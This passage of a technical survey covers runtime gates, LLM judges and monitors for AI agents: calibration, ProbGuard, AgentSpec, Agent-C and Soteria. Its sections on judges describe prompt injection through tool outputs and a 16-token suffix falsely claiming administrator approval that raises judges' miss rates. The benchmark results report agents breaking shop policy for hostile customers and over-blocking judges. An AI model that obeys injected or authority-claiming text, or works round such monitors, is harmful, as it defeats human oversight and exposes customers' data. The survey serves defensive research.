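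Ray attributes the difference from edit automata to irreversibility, but irreversibility only rules out undoing a payment. Whether a payment can be held back depends on the tools. If a payment service has separate calls for reserving and transferring money, a designer can instead write a safety property that forbids transferring reserved money before the confirmation. Without such a service, the designer can forbid a new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed, which limits the damage to one payment. The designer can also prove, before anything runs, that the agent's plan contains the confirmation, as Soteria does.

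### One counter for each recipient and day

The daily cap is a safety property, but the gate needs the right memory to enforce it. A single running total won't do, because it would mix up the recipients. A fixed number of totals won't do either, because nobody knows in advance how many recipients there will be. Ray's gate keeps a separate counter spent[k, w] for each recipient k and day w, and each counter starts at zero. It allows a transfer of amount v if

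spent[k, w] + v ≤ c

and then adds v to the counter. With a cap of $500, the assistant can send $300 to Ana and $300 to Ben on Monday. A further $250 to Ana would bring her total to $550, so the gate blocks it. On Tuesday the same transfer goes through, because Ana's Tuesday counter is still at zero.

The date has to come from a trusted clock, because a manipulated agent that supplied it could write tomorrow's date and get a fresh allowance. Each day has its own counter, so the gate never has to reset one and the counters only go up. This doesn't affect the gate's work, but it matters a great deal for analyzing the rules in advance.

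If no sequence of actions can break a set of rules, the rules forbid nothing, and their author has probably made a mistake. Ray proves that no program can tell, for every set of rules, whether this is the case once the rule language has two counters that can go up and down and that the rules can test for zero. Two such counters and a finite list of instructions form a Minsky machine, which can carry out any computation. A rule set can simulate such a machine and enter its violation state exactly when the machine halts. A program that could tell whether the violation state is reachable could then tell whether any given computation ends, which no program can do.

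The gate still checks each action in turn against the rules and blocks the actions that break them, but inspection in advance becomes impossible in general.

Ray identifies a more limited rule language that can still be analyzed. Its counters only go up, its rules compare a counter only with a fixed number and never with another counter, and an action that names a recipient involves only that recipient's counters. These restrictions allow two simplifications that make the analysis finite. With a cap of $500, a count of $501 has the same consequences as a count of $5,000, so the analysis needs only finitely many values. And if a sequence of transfers exceeds the cap for Ana, the transfers to Ana in that sequence exceed it on their own, so the analysis can follow a single recipient. The problem is then in PSPACE, which means the memory needed to solve it grows at most polynomially with the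 size of the rules, though the time may grow exponentially.

This language can express the daily cap, the ban after revocation, rate limits, and a requirement to identify a customer before opening a record. Limits on the total value of a trading agent's orders have much the same form. The language can't express a cap on spending net of refunds, because a refund would lower the count. Ray's proof doesn't cover such a cap, though it may still be possible to analyze one by other means.

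### Rules that need a judge

To enforce the ban on emailing personal data, the gate needs a judge. Suppose the judge gives each proposed email a score between 0 and 1, and the gate blocks the email if the score is at or above a threshold θ. The gate misses a violation with probability β and blocks a legitimate email with probability α. Lowering θ reduces misses but increases false blocks.

For a given body of information about each email, there is a lowest possible false-block rate at each miss rate. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, by which the best rule blocks an email when the information is sufficiently more likely for a violation than for a legitimate email. A better threshold, a combination of scores or any other processing of the same information cannot improve on that limit. A judge can improve on it only by using more information.

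Ray tested whether judges use the source of an instruction and found that this varied by judge. The experiment used 123 pairs of cases with the same tool call and the same text. In one case the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from the output of a tool, which has no authority to give orders. A judge with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorized case the higher score in 116 pairs. A judge with 3 billion parameters did so in 15 pairs and gave equal scores in the other 108. An even smaller judge never distinguished between the two cases.

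In a larger comparison, 23 judges scored 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a test suite for attacks that place hostile instructions in the data an agent reads. Ray treated the 97 instructions from users as legitimate and the 35 from attackers as violations. The chance that a judge scored a random violation higher than a random legitimate instruction ranged from 66 to 86 percent across the judges. Bigger models were not consistently better. These figures probably understate how well a judge could do in practice, because the judges read the instructions without the surrounding conversation, and some of the attackers' instructions look harmless on their own.

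Such an average is also little help in deciding whether a judge is good enough for a particular job. Ray recommends stating a concrete target instead, such as missing at most 5 percent of violations and blocking at most 10 percent of legitimate actions.

### Certifying a miss rate

Conformal calibration is a statistical method for choosing the threshold so that the miss rate comes with a guarantee, whatever the quality of the judge. Suppose the developers have n examples that people have labeled as violations, and the judge has scored them all. Let δ be the tolerated chance that an episode contains a violation that goes through, and H the number of steps in an episode. Ray's gate uses the k-th lowest of the n scores as its threshold, where

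k = ⌊(n + 1) δ / H⌋

and the half-brackets mean rounding down. If k is zero, the gate blocks everything.

To see why this works, it helps to consider a single step (H = 1). If a new violation comes from the same source as the n old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking of all the scores. The gate misses it only if its score is below the k-th lowest old score, which has probability at most k / (n + 1), and this is at most δ. The argument makes no assumption about how the judge works. For several steps, the method divides the tolerated risk equally among them.

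The rule also determines how many labeled violations a useful certificate requires. Unless n is at least H/δ − 1, k is zero:

| Tolerated risk | Violations needed, 1 step | Violations needed, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 199 |
| 5% | 19 | 399 |
| 1% | 99 | 1,999 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 19,999 |

With 98 labeled violations, this method can certify a 1 percent miss rate only for a gate that blocks everything. With 99, the threshold is the lowest score among them, so a single violation that the judge scored low can make the gate block many legitimate actions. Developers can avoid the factor of 20 by calibrating on whole episodes instead of single steps, but those episodes must resemble the ones the agent will encounter in use.

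The certificate's 1 percent is also only an average over all the sets of 99 violations that the developers might have collected. The true miss rate for the set they did collect may be higher. If the scores have no ties, the chance that it exceeds 1 percent is 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37 percent. To be 95 percent confident that the true miss rate is at most 1 percent, the developers need 299 violations, with the lowest score as the threshold, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5 percent. The 3/n rule for clean tests approximates this calculation and gives 300.

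Ray's experiments show that a gate certified to limit missed violations can block many legitimate actions. Splitting the 35 violations from AgentDojo into halves for calibration and testing left 17 or 18 for calibration. A 5 percent target needs 19, so the gate blocked everything with all 23 judges. At a 10 percent target, a gate that used Google's Gemma-2-9B as its judge missed about 1 percent of violations but blocked 78 percent of the legitimate instructions. On 60 hand-made tool calls, a gate with a 7-billion-parameter judge and the same 10 percent target missed 6.4 percent of the violations and blocked only 3 percent of the legitimate calls. Those calls were easier to tell apart, so a developer can't infer from somebody else's data how many legitimate calls a certified gate will block.

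Everything so far assumes that future violations resemble the labeled ones. An attacker can make sure that they don't. If an attacker's changes to the text that the judge reads can raise the miss rate by at most η per step, at any threshold, Ray's bound on the chance of a bad episode becomes

δ + H × η

A developer can restore the original guarantee by calibrating each step to a stricter target, δ/H − η, but only if someone has verified η and it is smaller than δ/H.

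Nobody seems close to verifying a margin that small. Ray added a fixed suffix of 16 tokens (words or parts of words), claiming that an administrator had approved the action, to each of the 35 violations. With a threshold of 0.5, the miss rates of 8 out of 11 judges rose by between 20 and 60 percentage points. Gemma-2-9B's rose from 23 to 80 percent. The results for the other three were inconclusive, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed fewer violations with the suffix than without it. This was a single crude attack, not tailored to any of the judges, so a determined attacker could probably do more damage. The same suffix has no effect on the daily cap, because the gate compares amounts and does not process the text.

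### What an agent does after a block

A judge's miss rate and false-block rate describe how it handles a fixed set of proposals, but the proposals change once a gate is in place. An agent that can't email a file may give up or try to upload it somewhere else.

Ray proves with a small example that records of an agent without a gate can't reveal which of these will happen. Suppose an agent makes two proposals, and the judge gives every proposal the same score, so the gate can't tell them apart. The first is a violation with probability q. If the gate allows it, the second is always legitimate. If the gate blocks it, the second is still legitimate for agent A, but for agent B it is a violation with probability p. Without a gate, A and B behave identically. A gate that must never let a violation through has to block the first proposal of both agents and the second proposal of B. The average number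 of legitimate proposals that it blocks per episode is

1 − q for A, and (1 − q) + (1 − p) for B

If p and q are both one half, the gate blocks twice as many legitimate proposals from B as from A. This difference cannot be predicted from ungated runs, because they are the same for both agents.

If the developers do know how an agent reacts to a block, they can compute the best gate, which may need to remember earlier scores. Ray calculates this for another invented agent. Its first proposal gets a high score 40 percent of the time and a low score otherwise. The proposal is a violation with probability 0.8 if the score is high and 0.2 if it is low. If the gate blocks it, the agent makes a second proposal, which gets the same score whatever the first one scored. This second proposal is a violation with probability 0.6 after a high first score and 0.02 after a low one. Suppose that the gate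 may let a violation through in at most 5 percent of episodes. The best gate that remembers the first score then blocks an average of 0.55 legitimate proposals per episode, compared with 0.86 for the best gate without that memory and 1.14 for the best gate with one fixed threshold.

To observe the effect in a real agent, Ray ran a small open model (Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters) through AgentDojo's tasks while hostile instructions tried to divert it. There were 949 episodes without a gate and 949 with each of two gates:

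| | No gate | Gate with 7B judge, threshold 0.7 | Gate with 3B judge, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 45 (4.7%) | 30 (3.2%) | 4 (0.4%) |
| User tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |
| Proposed calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |

The gate with the 3B judge stopped most attacks because it blocked most calls of any kind. In AgentDojo's office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, it blocked 85 percent of calls and cut task completion from 26 to 16 percent. The improvement with the 7B judge was not statistically significant. The two judges had different thresholds, so the table doesn't show that the smaller model is the better judge.

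Ray then repeated 389 of the episodes and compared them in pairs. With the 3B judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With the 7B judge, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking sends an agent down new paths. That is plausible but unproven, because results also vary when nothing has changed. On the same 389 episodes, the agent without a gate had 45 successful attacks in the first experiment and 38 in the repetition. Comparing two ungated runs episode by episode would show how many of the 5 and the 22 are due to chance.

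### Predicting violations with ProbGuard

A gate blocks a forbidden action just before it happens, but some rules can be broken without any such action. Suppose a household robot must never be away from the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. If the robot leaves and does not return, the passage of time breaks the rule, and no gate can block that. A gate could enforce a stricter rule, that the robot may not leave at all while the stove is on, but this would also forbid an absence of ten seconds.

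*Pro2Guard* (Wang and Sun, 2025) proposed a monitor that estimates the chance of a future violation and intervenes when it gets too high. Wang and Sun renamed the system ProbGuard in a later version for the software engineering conference ASE 2026. The stove rule is adapted from their example, which does not include the ten minutes.

ProbGuard first reduces each moment of a recorded run to the facts that matter for the rule. For the stove rule there are three: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. Each combination of answers is one state. From the recorded runs, ProbGuard then counts how often each state follows each other state and estimates the probability of a move from state i to state j as

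(nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

where nᵢⱼ is the number of observed moves from i to j, nᵢ the number of all moves out of i, and kᵢ the number of states that can possibly follow i. The added 1 gives a small probability to moves that are possible but that nobody has observed, whereas AgentGuard gives them none. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one.

While the agent runs, ProbGuard looks up the agent's current state and uses the chain to compute the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state. If this probability falls below a threshold θ, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. The language model may ignore the warning.

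Another of Wang and Sun's examples is a robot that must not run a microwave with a fork inside. In their model the chance of this is 4 percent at the start and 34 percent once the fork is in the microwave, so with a limit of 5 percent the monitor intervenes before the robot switches the microwave on. A gate could enforce this rule exactly, without a prediction, by blocking the switch whenever there is a fork inside. Prediction is useful here only if an early warning helps the robot find a better plan.

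Wang and Sun tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024:

| Response and threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop, 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop, 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop, 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn, 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At the strictest setting, ProbGuard removed 94 percent of the unsafe runs, but the agent completed only about one task in ten. With warnings, the agent completed 47.7 percent of the tasks, and one run in seven was still unsafe. The original abstract gives the completion rate for warnings as 80.4 percent, which is relative to what the agent achieved without a monitor.

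The second set of tests used Apollo, a self-driving system that contains no language model. The rules concerned traffic lights, traffic jams and collisions. Other cars can break the collision rule whatever Apollo does, so no gate can enforce it exactly. ProbGuard warned of the violation in advance in all seven scenarios, at every threshold θ that Wang and Sun tried. The longest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, with θ at 0.7, but at that threshold ProbGuard also raised an alarm in every safe run. With θ at 0.3 it raised no false alarms, but in one scenario the warning came a hundredth of a second before the violation. The monitor needs about a tenth of a second to compute, so the 100 percent detection rate includes warnings that come too late to act on.

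ProbGuard comes with a guarantee of a kind that statisticians call "probably approximately correct". If the developers collect enough runs, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimated chance of staying safe differs from the true one by at most ε:

Pr(|estimated chance − true chance| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Wang and Sun set ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05. With these values, an estimate of 90 percent safe is compatible with a true figure of 80 percent, a wide margin for an irreversible action.

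This requires between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household tasks. For driving it requires between 185 and 1,016, but only because Wang and Sun drop the added 1 from the formula there and accept a narrower guarantee. Their experiments used 30 runs for each household task and each driving scenario. They state that this is fewer than the bound requires, so the reported results are measurements without a certificate.

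The other weakness is the choice of states. The guarantee covers errors in estimating the chain's probabilities after someone has chosen its states. If the risk depends on something the states leave out, such as whether the robot was told to wait for a delivery at the front door, the chain can give the wrong probability no matter how many runs are used to estimate it. Wang and Sun acknowledge that their bound doesn't cover this error.

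## A retail service agent: checking the order of actions as they are proposed

A program can check a shop's rules about order records and refunds without a judge or a forecast. For example, it needs only the list of earlier calls and one database field to decide whether an agent identified a customer before opening that customer's order. Kamath and colleagues presented Agent-C, a gate for such rules, in December 2025. They designed it partly in response to an earlier system with a simpler rule language.

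### AgentSpec and what it lacks

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) builds each rule from a trigger, a list of predicates and an enforcement. The trigger is an event, such as a proposed bank transfer. The predicates describe when the rule applies. The enforcement is the response, which can be to stop the agent, ask the user, run a fixed action or tell the model to reconsider. In the paper's example, a user regularly sends money to a son named Bob. The trigger is `Transfer`, the predicate is that the recipient is not a family member, and the enforcement is to ask the user. A transfer to the son goes through at once, while a transfer to a new colleague also named Bob waits for confirmation.

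With AgentSpec, a simulated household robot carried out none of the dangerous instructions in ten categories, and its success rate on harmless tasks fell only from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. But Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested.

Kamath and colleagues write that AgentSpec's rules can't refer to the data behind the tools, such as who owns an order, and that it checks sequences of actions on a best-effort basis without any formal guarantee. The first criticism goes too far, because an AgentSpec predicate is a Python function that receives the user's request and the history of the run, and a developer can have it query a database. The second criticism is stronger. AgentSpec has no built-in notion of "before" or "after", so a rule about order has to be written in ordinary Python, and a theorem about the rule language can't cover what that code does.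 One of AgentSpec's enforcements also returns the decision to the language model.

### The specification language

Agent-C makes order part of the language. A specification combines five predicates with "and", "or" and "not". In the table, P and P′ are tools and the φs are conditions on their arguments:

| Predicate | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forall(P, φ) | Every call of P satisfies φ | No deletion targets the root folder |
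| Exists(P, φ) | Some call of P satisfies φ | The agent creates resource 456 |
| Before(P, φ₁, P′, φ₂) | Every call of P that satisfies φ₁ comes after a call of P′ that satisfies φ₂ | The agent opens a file before reading it |
| After(P, φ₁, P′, φ₂) | Every call of P that satisfies φ₁ comes before a call of P′ that satisfies φ₂ | The agent closes every file it opens |
| Seq(P, φ₁, P′, φ₂) | The trace contains a suitable call of P and, later, one of P′ | The agent uses resource 123 and then disposes of it |

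Before and Seq are easy to confuse. An agent that never reads a file satisfies the Before rule in the table, but an agent that never uses resource 123 breaks the Seq rule.

Conditions can also contain `output(f)`, the result of an earlier call f, and `state(...)`, which calls a state function like the one in the refund rule, so the gate can look up who owns an order without showing the answer to the model.

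Chaining Before rules can block actions that the developer meant to allow. Suppose a shop lets anybody browse its catalogue but wants the agent to identify the customer and then search the catalogue before each exchange. A developer might write one rule that requires a search before every exchange and another that requires identification before every search. Together they produce the right order, but they also stop anonymous customers from browsing. Kamath and colleagues warn about chains of Before rules for this reason and suggest combinations of Seq instead, although those would require the whole sequence to occur in every session.

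The language also has no operator for adding up amounts over a trace. To enforce Ray's daily cap on transfers, a developer would have to supply a state function that returns the day's running total.

Checking for consent requires an extra tool, because the trace contains only tool calls and a customer's "yes" is a message. Kamath and colleagues add `action_confirmed`, which only records that the customer approved a certain action, so that Before rules can require it. But the model makes this call itself, so the gate guarantees only that the model recorded an approval before it cancelled an order, not that the customer gave one.

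### An order lookup before identification

Aarav Anderson, a simulated customer, wants to exchange two tea kettles from order #W4316152. His script gives his name and postcode, 19031. The agent, based on the small open model Qwen3-8B, first proposes `get_order_details` for that order.

The trace is still empty. The relevant rule, for identification by name and postcode, is roughly

Before(get_order_details(o), True, f: find_user_id_by_name_zip(…), output(f) = state(order_belongs_to(o)))

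with a matching version for identification by email. The full rule also requires that the order exist and that the identification not have returned an error. Agent-C provisionally adds the proposed call to the trace at position 0 and looks up the owner of the order, whose account number we can call u. Then it gives Z3 the trace and the rule together:

a(0) = get_order_details ∧ x(0) = #W4316152 ∧ owner(0) = u

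∧ ∀t. a(t) = get_order_details ⇒ ∃t′ < t. identifies(a(t′)) ∧ r(t′) = owner(t)

Here a(t), x(t) and r(t) are the tool, argument and result at position t, and "identifies" stands for either of the two identification tools. Two further clauses require the trace to end at some point and stay ended.

At t = 0 the rule demands an identification at an earlier position, and there is none. Later calls can't help, because they get higher numbers. Z3 therefore finds the formula unsatisfiable, and Agent-C discards the call. In the next round the model worked out that it had to identify the customer first. Ignoring any error messages in the trace, the steps are:

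| Proposed call | Check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `get_order_details` for #W4316152 | No position before 0 | Unsatisfiable, so the gate blocks the call |
| `find_user_id_by_name_zip` for Aarav Anderson, 19031 | Nothing has to come first | Satisfiable, so the call runs and returns u |
| `get_order_details` for #W4316152 | Position 0 identified u, who owns the order | Satisfiable, so the call runs |

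The agent then completed the exchange without breaking a rule. When DynaGuard, an LLM judge, replaced Agent-C, the agent opened the order and disclosed details from it before identifying the customer. DynaGuard also rejected many other calls, and the exchange failed.

Agent-C approves a proposed call if at least one continuation complies with the rules. Requiring every continuation to comply would block every call, because an agent could always break a rule later. However, the compliant continuation that Z3 finds may rely on later calls that this particular model will never make.

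### A refund to PayPal

The formula for the PayPal refund is simpler. Suppose the trace already contains the customer's identification and the order lookup when the agent proposes the return with `paypal_9497703` as the payment method. Both halves of the refund condition fail, so it becomes

(false = true) ∨ false

which no continuation can make true. Aarav's lookup became legal once another call had come first, but no earlier call can legalize this refund. The model has to change the argument or give up. In the test it refused the refund and passed the case to a human employee, although the script told the customer not to let it do that.

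### Backtracking and resampling

After the gate rejects a call, the model has to produce another, and how it does so depends on how much access the developer has to the model.

With an open-weight model, Agent-C controls generation token by token. It uses a grammar that makes the model produce the tool name first, then one argument at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, for example text where the tool expects a number, Agent-C deletes only that argument and lets the model continue from there. When the call is complete, Agent-C runs the state functions and queries Z3. If the call is rejected, Agent-C goes back to just before the tool name. The model doesn't have to process the long prompt again, because its internal record of the prompt is still valid.

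Kamath and colleagues describe this as detecting violations during token generation, but in their published algorithm only the type check runs on partial calls. Z3 checks a call only once it is complete. The guarantee is the same either way, because no tool runs until its call passes the Z3 check.

Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so Agent-C can't steer Claude or GPT-5 this way. It takes a whole call, checks it, discards it if necessary, and sends the entire prompt again. A comparison on Qwen3-8B, which allows both methods, shows the price:

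| | Retail, backtracking | Retail, resampling | Airline, backtracking | Airline, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 42.1% | 36.5% | 39.3% | 36.7% |
| Input tokens per model invocation | 4,156 | 5,437 | 3,885 | 6,522 |
| Output tokens per model invocation | 359 | 600 | 415 | 899 |
| Rejected tokens per model invocation | 18 | 257 | 23 | 498 |

Both methods achieved 100 percent conformance. On the airline tasks, resampling wasted more than half of the model's output, and a company that pays by the token would pay for the wasted tokens too.

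### When no permitted call comes

Agent-C limits the number of attempts. If the last one fails, it runs an extra tool, `emit_error`, instead of the forbidden call. This tool only adds a message about the possible reasons for the failure to the model's next prompt. The model can then try something else, explain the problem to the customer or hand over to a human.

The error message may matter more than the repeated attempts. Kamath and colleagues ran Claude at temperature zero, where a model usually gives the same answer to the same prompt. The resampling algorithm, as printed, sends the same prompt each time, so Claude probably corrects itself mostly after it has read the error.

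An After rule is different because the gate can't enforce it by blocking calls. Suppose the agent must later close every file it opens. When it opens a file, Z3 finds a continuation in which the agent closes it, so the call is approved. The same is true at each later step, so the rule never blocks a call. When the model stops making calls, Agent-C adds an end marker and checks whether the finished trace satisfies the specification. If the file is still open, the check fails, but the gate can't make the agent close it. The session closes with an error marker, and someone else has to close the file.

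In the formal description of Agent-C, any message without a tool call ends the session, but a real agent often asks the customer a question and then continues. This makes no difference for Before rules, which include all the shop rules that the paper prints in full. For an After rule, developers would have to decide which message ends the session.

### What the soundness theorem covers

Kamath and colleagues extend their theorem about single calls to whole sessions, proving that every session that ends with the normal end marker complies with the specification. The proof depends on a restriction in Agent-C's language, which lets rules refer only to the results of earlier calls and to data that the gate has already read. The gate approves a call before the tool returns a result, so if a rule could refer to that result, the result could turn an approved call into a violation. Under this restriction,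 the trigger of an After rule can use only the arguments of a call, so a shop can't directly write "if a refund returns an error, transfer the customer to a human".

The test environment meets the condition that nothing else changes the tools' data, because each simulated customer has exclusive use of the database. In a real shop, two agents could serve the same account at once, and either agent's action could invalidate a check that the other had already passed. To prevent this, the database would have to lock the relevant records from the check until the call has finished. The theorem also requires a faithful specification and correct state functions.

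### Results with ordinary customers

The main test used τ-bench's 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, with three trials of each experiment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated the customers. The agents were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and three sizes of Qwen3, all from 2025. Newer models may break fewer rules without a gate.

For comparison, Kamath and colleagues ran the Qwen3 models with AgentSpec, for which they wrote the rules themselves, and with DynaGuard. Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, describe a family of models that read a policy in plain language and a conversation, decide whether the conversation breaks any rule and can explain the verdict. The version in this test has 8 billion parameters. These are the results for the largest Qwen3 model and the two closed models, in percent:

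| Agent | Retail conformance | Retail task success | Airline conformance | Airline task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no gate | 93.0 | 76.5 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100 | 80.5 | 100 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5, no gate | 91.9 | 71.0 | 71.3 | 38.0 |
| GPT-5, Agent-C | 100 | 73.6 | 100 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, no gate | 37.7 | 25.5 | 35.3 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard | 77.1 | 9.6 | 69.4 | 17.0 |
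| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84.1 | 37.4 | 79.3 | 38.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 100 | 53.3 | 100 | 35.8 |

The paper's abstract gives different figures, with Agent-C raising conformance from 77.4 to 100 percent for Claude and from 83.7 to 100 percent for GPT-5. Those averages include 34 tasks with hostile customers. On the 165 ordinary tasks alone, both models complied in about 86 percent of cases without a gate. The averages for the open-weight models, which also cover both kinds of task, are 37.79 percent without a gate, 73.8 percent with DynaGuard, 82.27 percent with AgentSpec and 100 percent with Agent-C. A score of 100 percent provides less independent evidence if the scorer and the gate apply the same rules.

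The abstract also reports that task success rose from 71.8 to 75.2 percent for Claude and from 66.1 to 70.6 percent for GPT-5. These numbers don't follow from the paper's tables. Pooling the ordinary tasks gives a rise from 66.1 to 69.3 percent for Claude and from 61.0 to 64.3 percent for GPT-5. The tables therefore show a gain of about three points, but at lower success rates than the abstract reports. Claude's gain in the airline domain is less than one task out of 50.

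A gate improves task success because this measure counts only tasks that the agent completes without breaking a rule. An agent that skips the identification fails even if it gets everything else right, and a gate that forces it to go back and identify the customer can turn that failure into a success. Weak models benefit most. Qwen3-8B with Agent-C completed 42.1 percent of the retail tasks, while the four times larger Qwen3-32B completed 25.5 percent without a gate.

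AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C on the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, by about one and a half tasks. AgentSpec's violations included cancellations that the airline's policy forbids and lookups of other customers' orders. A Python predicate could check who owns an order, so AgentSpec's conformance figures reflect the rules that Kamath and colleagues wrote for it at least as much as the system's limits.

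DynaGuard's poor results are also weaker evidence against judges than they appear. Hoover and colleagues trained it on chatbot conversations, with a median of two turns and four rules per policy. Here it had to judge tool calls under a much longer policy, and in the retail domain it blocked so many that the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with no gate. Researchers have since trained other judges, such as the models in *AdaGuard* (2026), to identify every rule that an agent's behavior violates. Kamath and colleagues didn't test DynaGuard or AgentSpec with Claude or GPT-5, on the grounds that neither can guarantee conformance, so their results don't show how close to conformance a strong agent with a good judge would come.

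### Results with hostile customers

Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 hostile tasks for each domain. Some customers in the shop ask to change a stranger's order and claim to have forgotten their other email address. Others refuse to identify themselves, insist that a delivered order is still pending or want to pay with a gift card they don't own. At the airline, customers try to change the number of passengers on a booking, obtain compensation reserved for higher membership levels or cancel after the deadline. A task counts as harmful if the agent breaks the policy and carries out the calls that the customer was after. In percent:

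| Agent | Retail conformance | Retail harm | Airline conformance | Airline harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no gate | 23.5 | 29.4 | 47.1 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5, no gate | 70.6 | 3.9 | 78.4 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, no gate | 70.6 | 13.7 | 84.3 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard | 66.7 | 19.6 | 90.2 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 98.0 | 2.0 | 100 | 0 |
| All five models, Agent-C | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

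Claude followed the rules in 93 percent of the ordinary retail tasks but in only 4 of the 17 hostile ones, so its record on ordinary tasks was a poor guide to its behavior with dishonest customers. In 5 of the other 13 hostile tasks it completed the harmful request, and in 8 it broke a rule without completing the request. Kamath and colleagues observed violations such as looking up another customer's details.

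With so few tasks, small differences in harm rate are weak evidence. In the shop, DynaGuard had ten harmful runs out of 51, compared with seven for the same model without a gate. Agent-C had none in 34 tasks, but by the 3/n rule that result by itself shows only that its harm rate is below about 9 percent. The theorem provides stronger support, if its assumptions hold.

The hostile tasks also don't test a request for a refund to a stranger's gift card, which the refund rule's condition on "gift_card" would allow. Both customers who try to redirect a refund ask for PayPal.

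### Time and memory

With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 333 seconds on average without a gate, 480 with Agent-C, 409 with AgentSpec and 494 with DynaGuard. Kamath and colleagues call Agent-C's 44 percent overhead modest. With the smaller models, Agent-C roughly doubled the time for retail tasks. The number of tokens per model call hardly changed, so the extra time must come from the checks, from repeated attempts or from longer conversations. Agent-C needed 2 gigabytes more graphics memory than the agent alone, while DynaGuard, which is a second language model, needed 14. The paper has no timings for Claude or GPT-5.

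Later systems try to reduce the computation each check needs. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) presents ContrAgent, which translates each temporal rule into a finite automaton in advance. At each call, the program only has to move the automaton to its next state. The paper reports that this is orders of magnitude faster than a check by a language model, but that comparison doesn't show how much time it saves over Z3.

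### Specifications written by a model

Few retailers employ people who can write temporal logic, so Kamath and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to translate the retail policy into it. They gave it the policy, descriptions of the tools, a list of the state functions and one worked example with detailed advice. On the ordinary retail tasks with Qwen3-8B, the generated specification led to 100 percent conformance and 42.11 percent task success, the same as the hand-written one.

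Kamath and colleagues call both versions correct and describe the generated one as longer, with redundant checks. But their printed example, a rule for `get_user_details`, which opens a customer's profile, raises doubts about the generated version. The hand-written rule requires the profile's user ID to match the result of an earlier identification. The generated rule, as printed, accepts any user ID once an identification by email has succeeded, so an identified customer could have the agent open another customer's profile.

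The redundant checks don't close this gap. They are six Before rules about other tools, such as those for cancellations and exchanges, joined by "or". A Before rule holds automatically if its tool never runs, so a session satisfies the whole group if it leaves any of the six tools unused, and nearly every session does.

The test couldn't have exposed the missing comparison, because its ordinary customers deal with their own accounts and none of the 17 hostile retail customers asks for someone else's profile. Someone has to read the rule to find the error.

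## An airline service agent: proving the plan before acting

When Agent-C blocks a call, the model receives an error message and has to find another way to finish the task, but sometimes there is none. Suppose a passenger wants to replace one trip with another. The agent books the new trip, which the rules allow, and then tries to cancel the old one, which no longer qualifies. Agent-C rightly blocks the cancellation, and the passenger now has two trips to pay for. The agent should have checked whether the old trip could be cancelled before booking the new one.

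*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents recover after having an action blocked. The study ran two small open models on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks, and had the same model, under a different prompt, judge each action. After a rejection, the agents completed the task in 21 percent of cases at best and almost never at worst. These figures may overstate the harm of blocking, because harder tasks draw more rejections and many would have failed anyway. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) caution in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* that the evidence comes from a single study. Their review of 38 studies found no system that gave formal guarantees for an agent's plan as a whole.

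He and colleagues designed Soteria to solve this problem by proving the plan before any tool runs. Its gate, which they call the monitor, still checks each tool call during execution.

### Tool contracts and policy specifications

A tool contract describes a single tool with a precondition P on the inputs and a postcondition Q on the inputs and the result. For example, a payment tool's contract may require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantee a confirmation number. A policy specification instead covers the whole trace, including the order of calls and the data passed between them.

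The main example in Soteria is a rule that the agent must make sure that the passenger hasn't flown any part of a trip before cancelling it. The agent can't leave this to the booking system. As Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, point out, the airline policy in τ²-bench warns twice that the system doesn't check the cancellation rules itself. The specification is

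∀c : Cancel-Resv. ∃c′ : No-Flown. c′ ≺ c ∧ rid(c′) = rid(c) ∧ result(c′) = true

where rid is the reservation number and No-Flown is a tool that returns true if the passenger hasn't yet flown any of the flights. In words, every cancellation comes after a call to No-Flown for the same reservation that returned true. The formula requires this particular call. An agent that read the flight dates in the reservation, correctly concluded that the trip hadn't begun and cancelled it would still violate the specification.

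A language model drafted the contracts and specifications, and He and colleagues checked and completed them by hand. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 24 formulas for the airline, 33 for the shop and 41 for Toolathlon, a collection of long tasks that involve files and other software.

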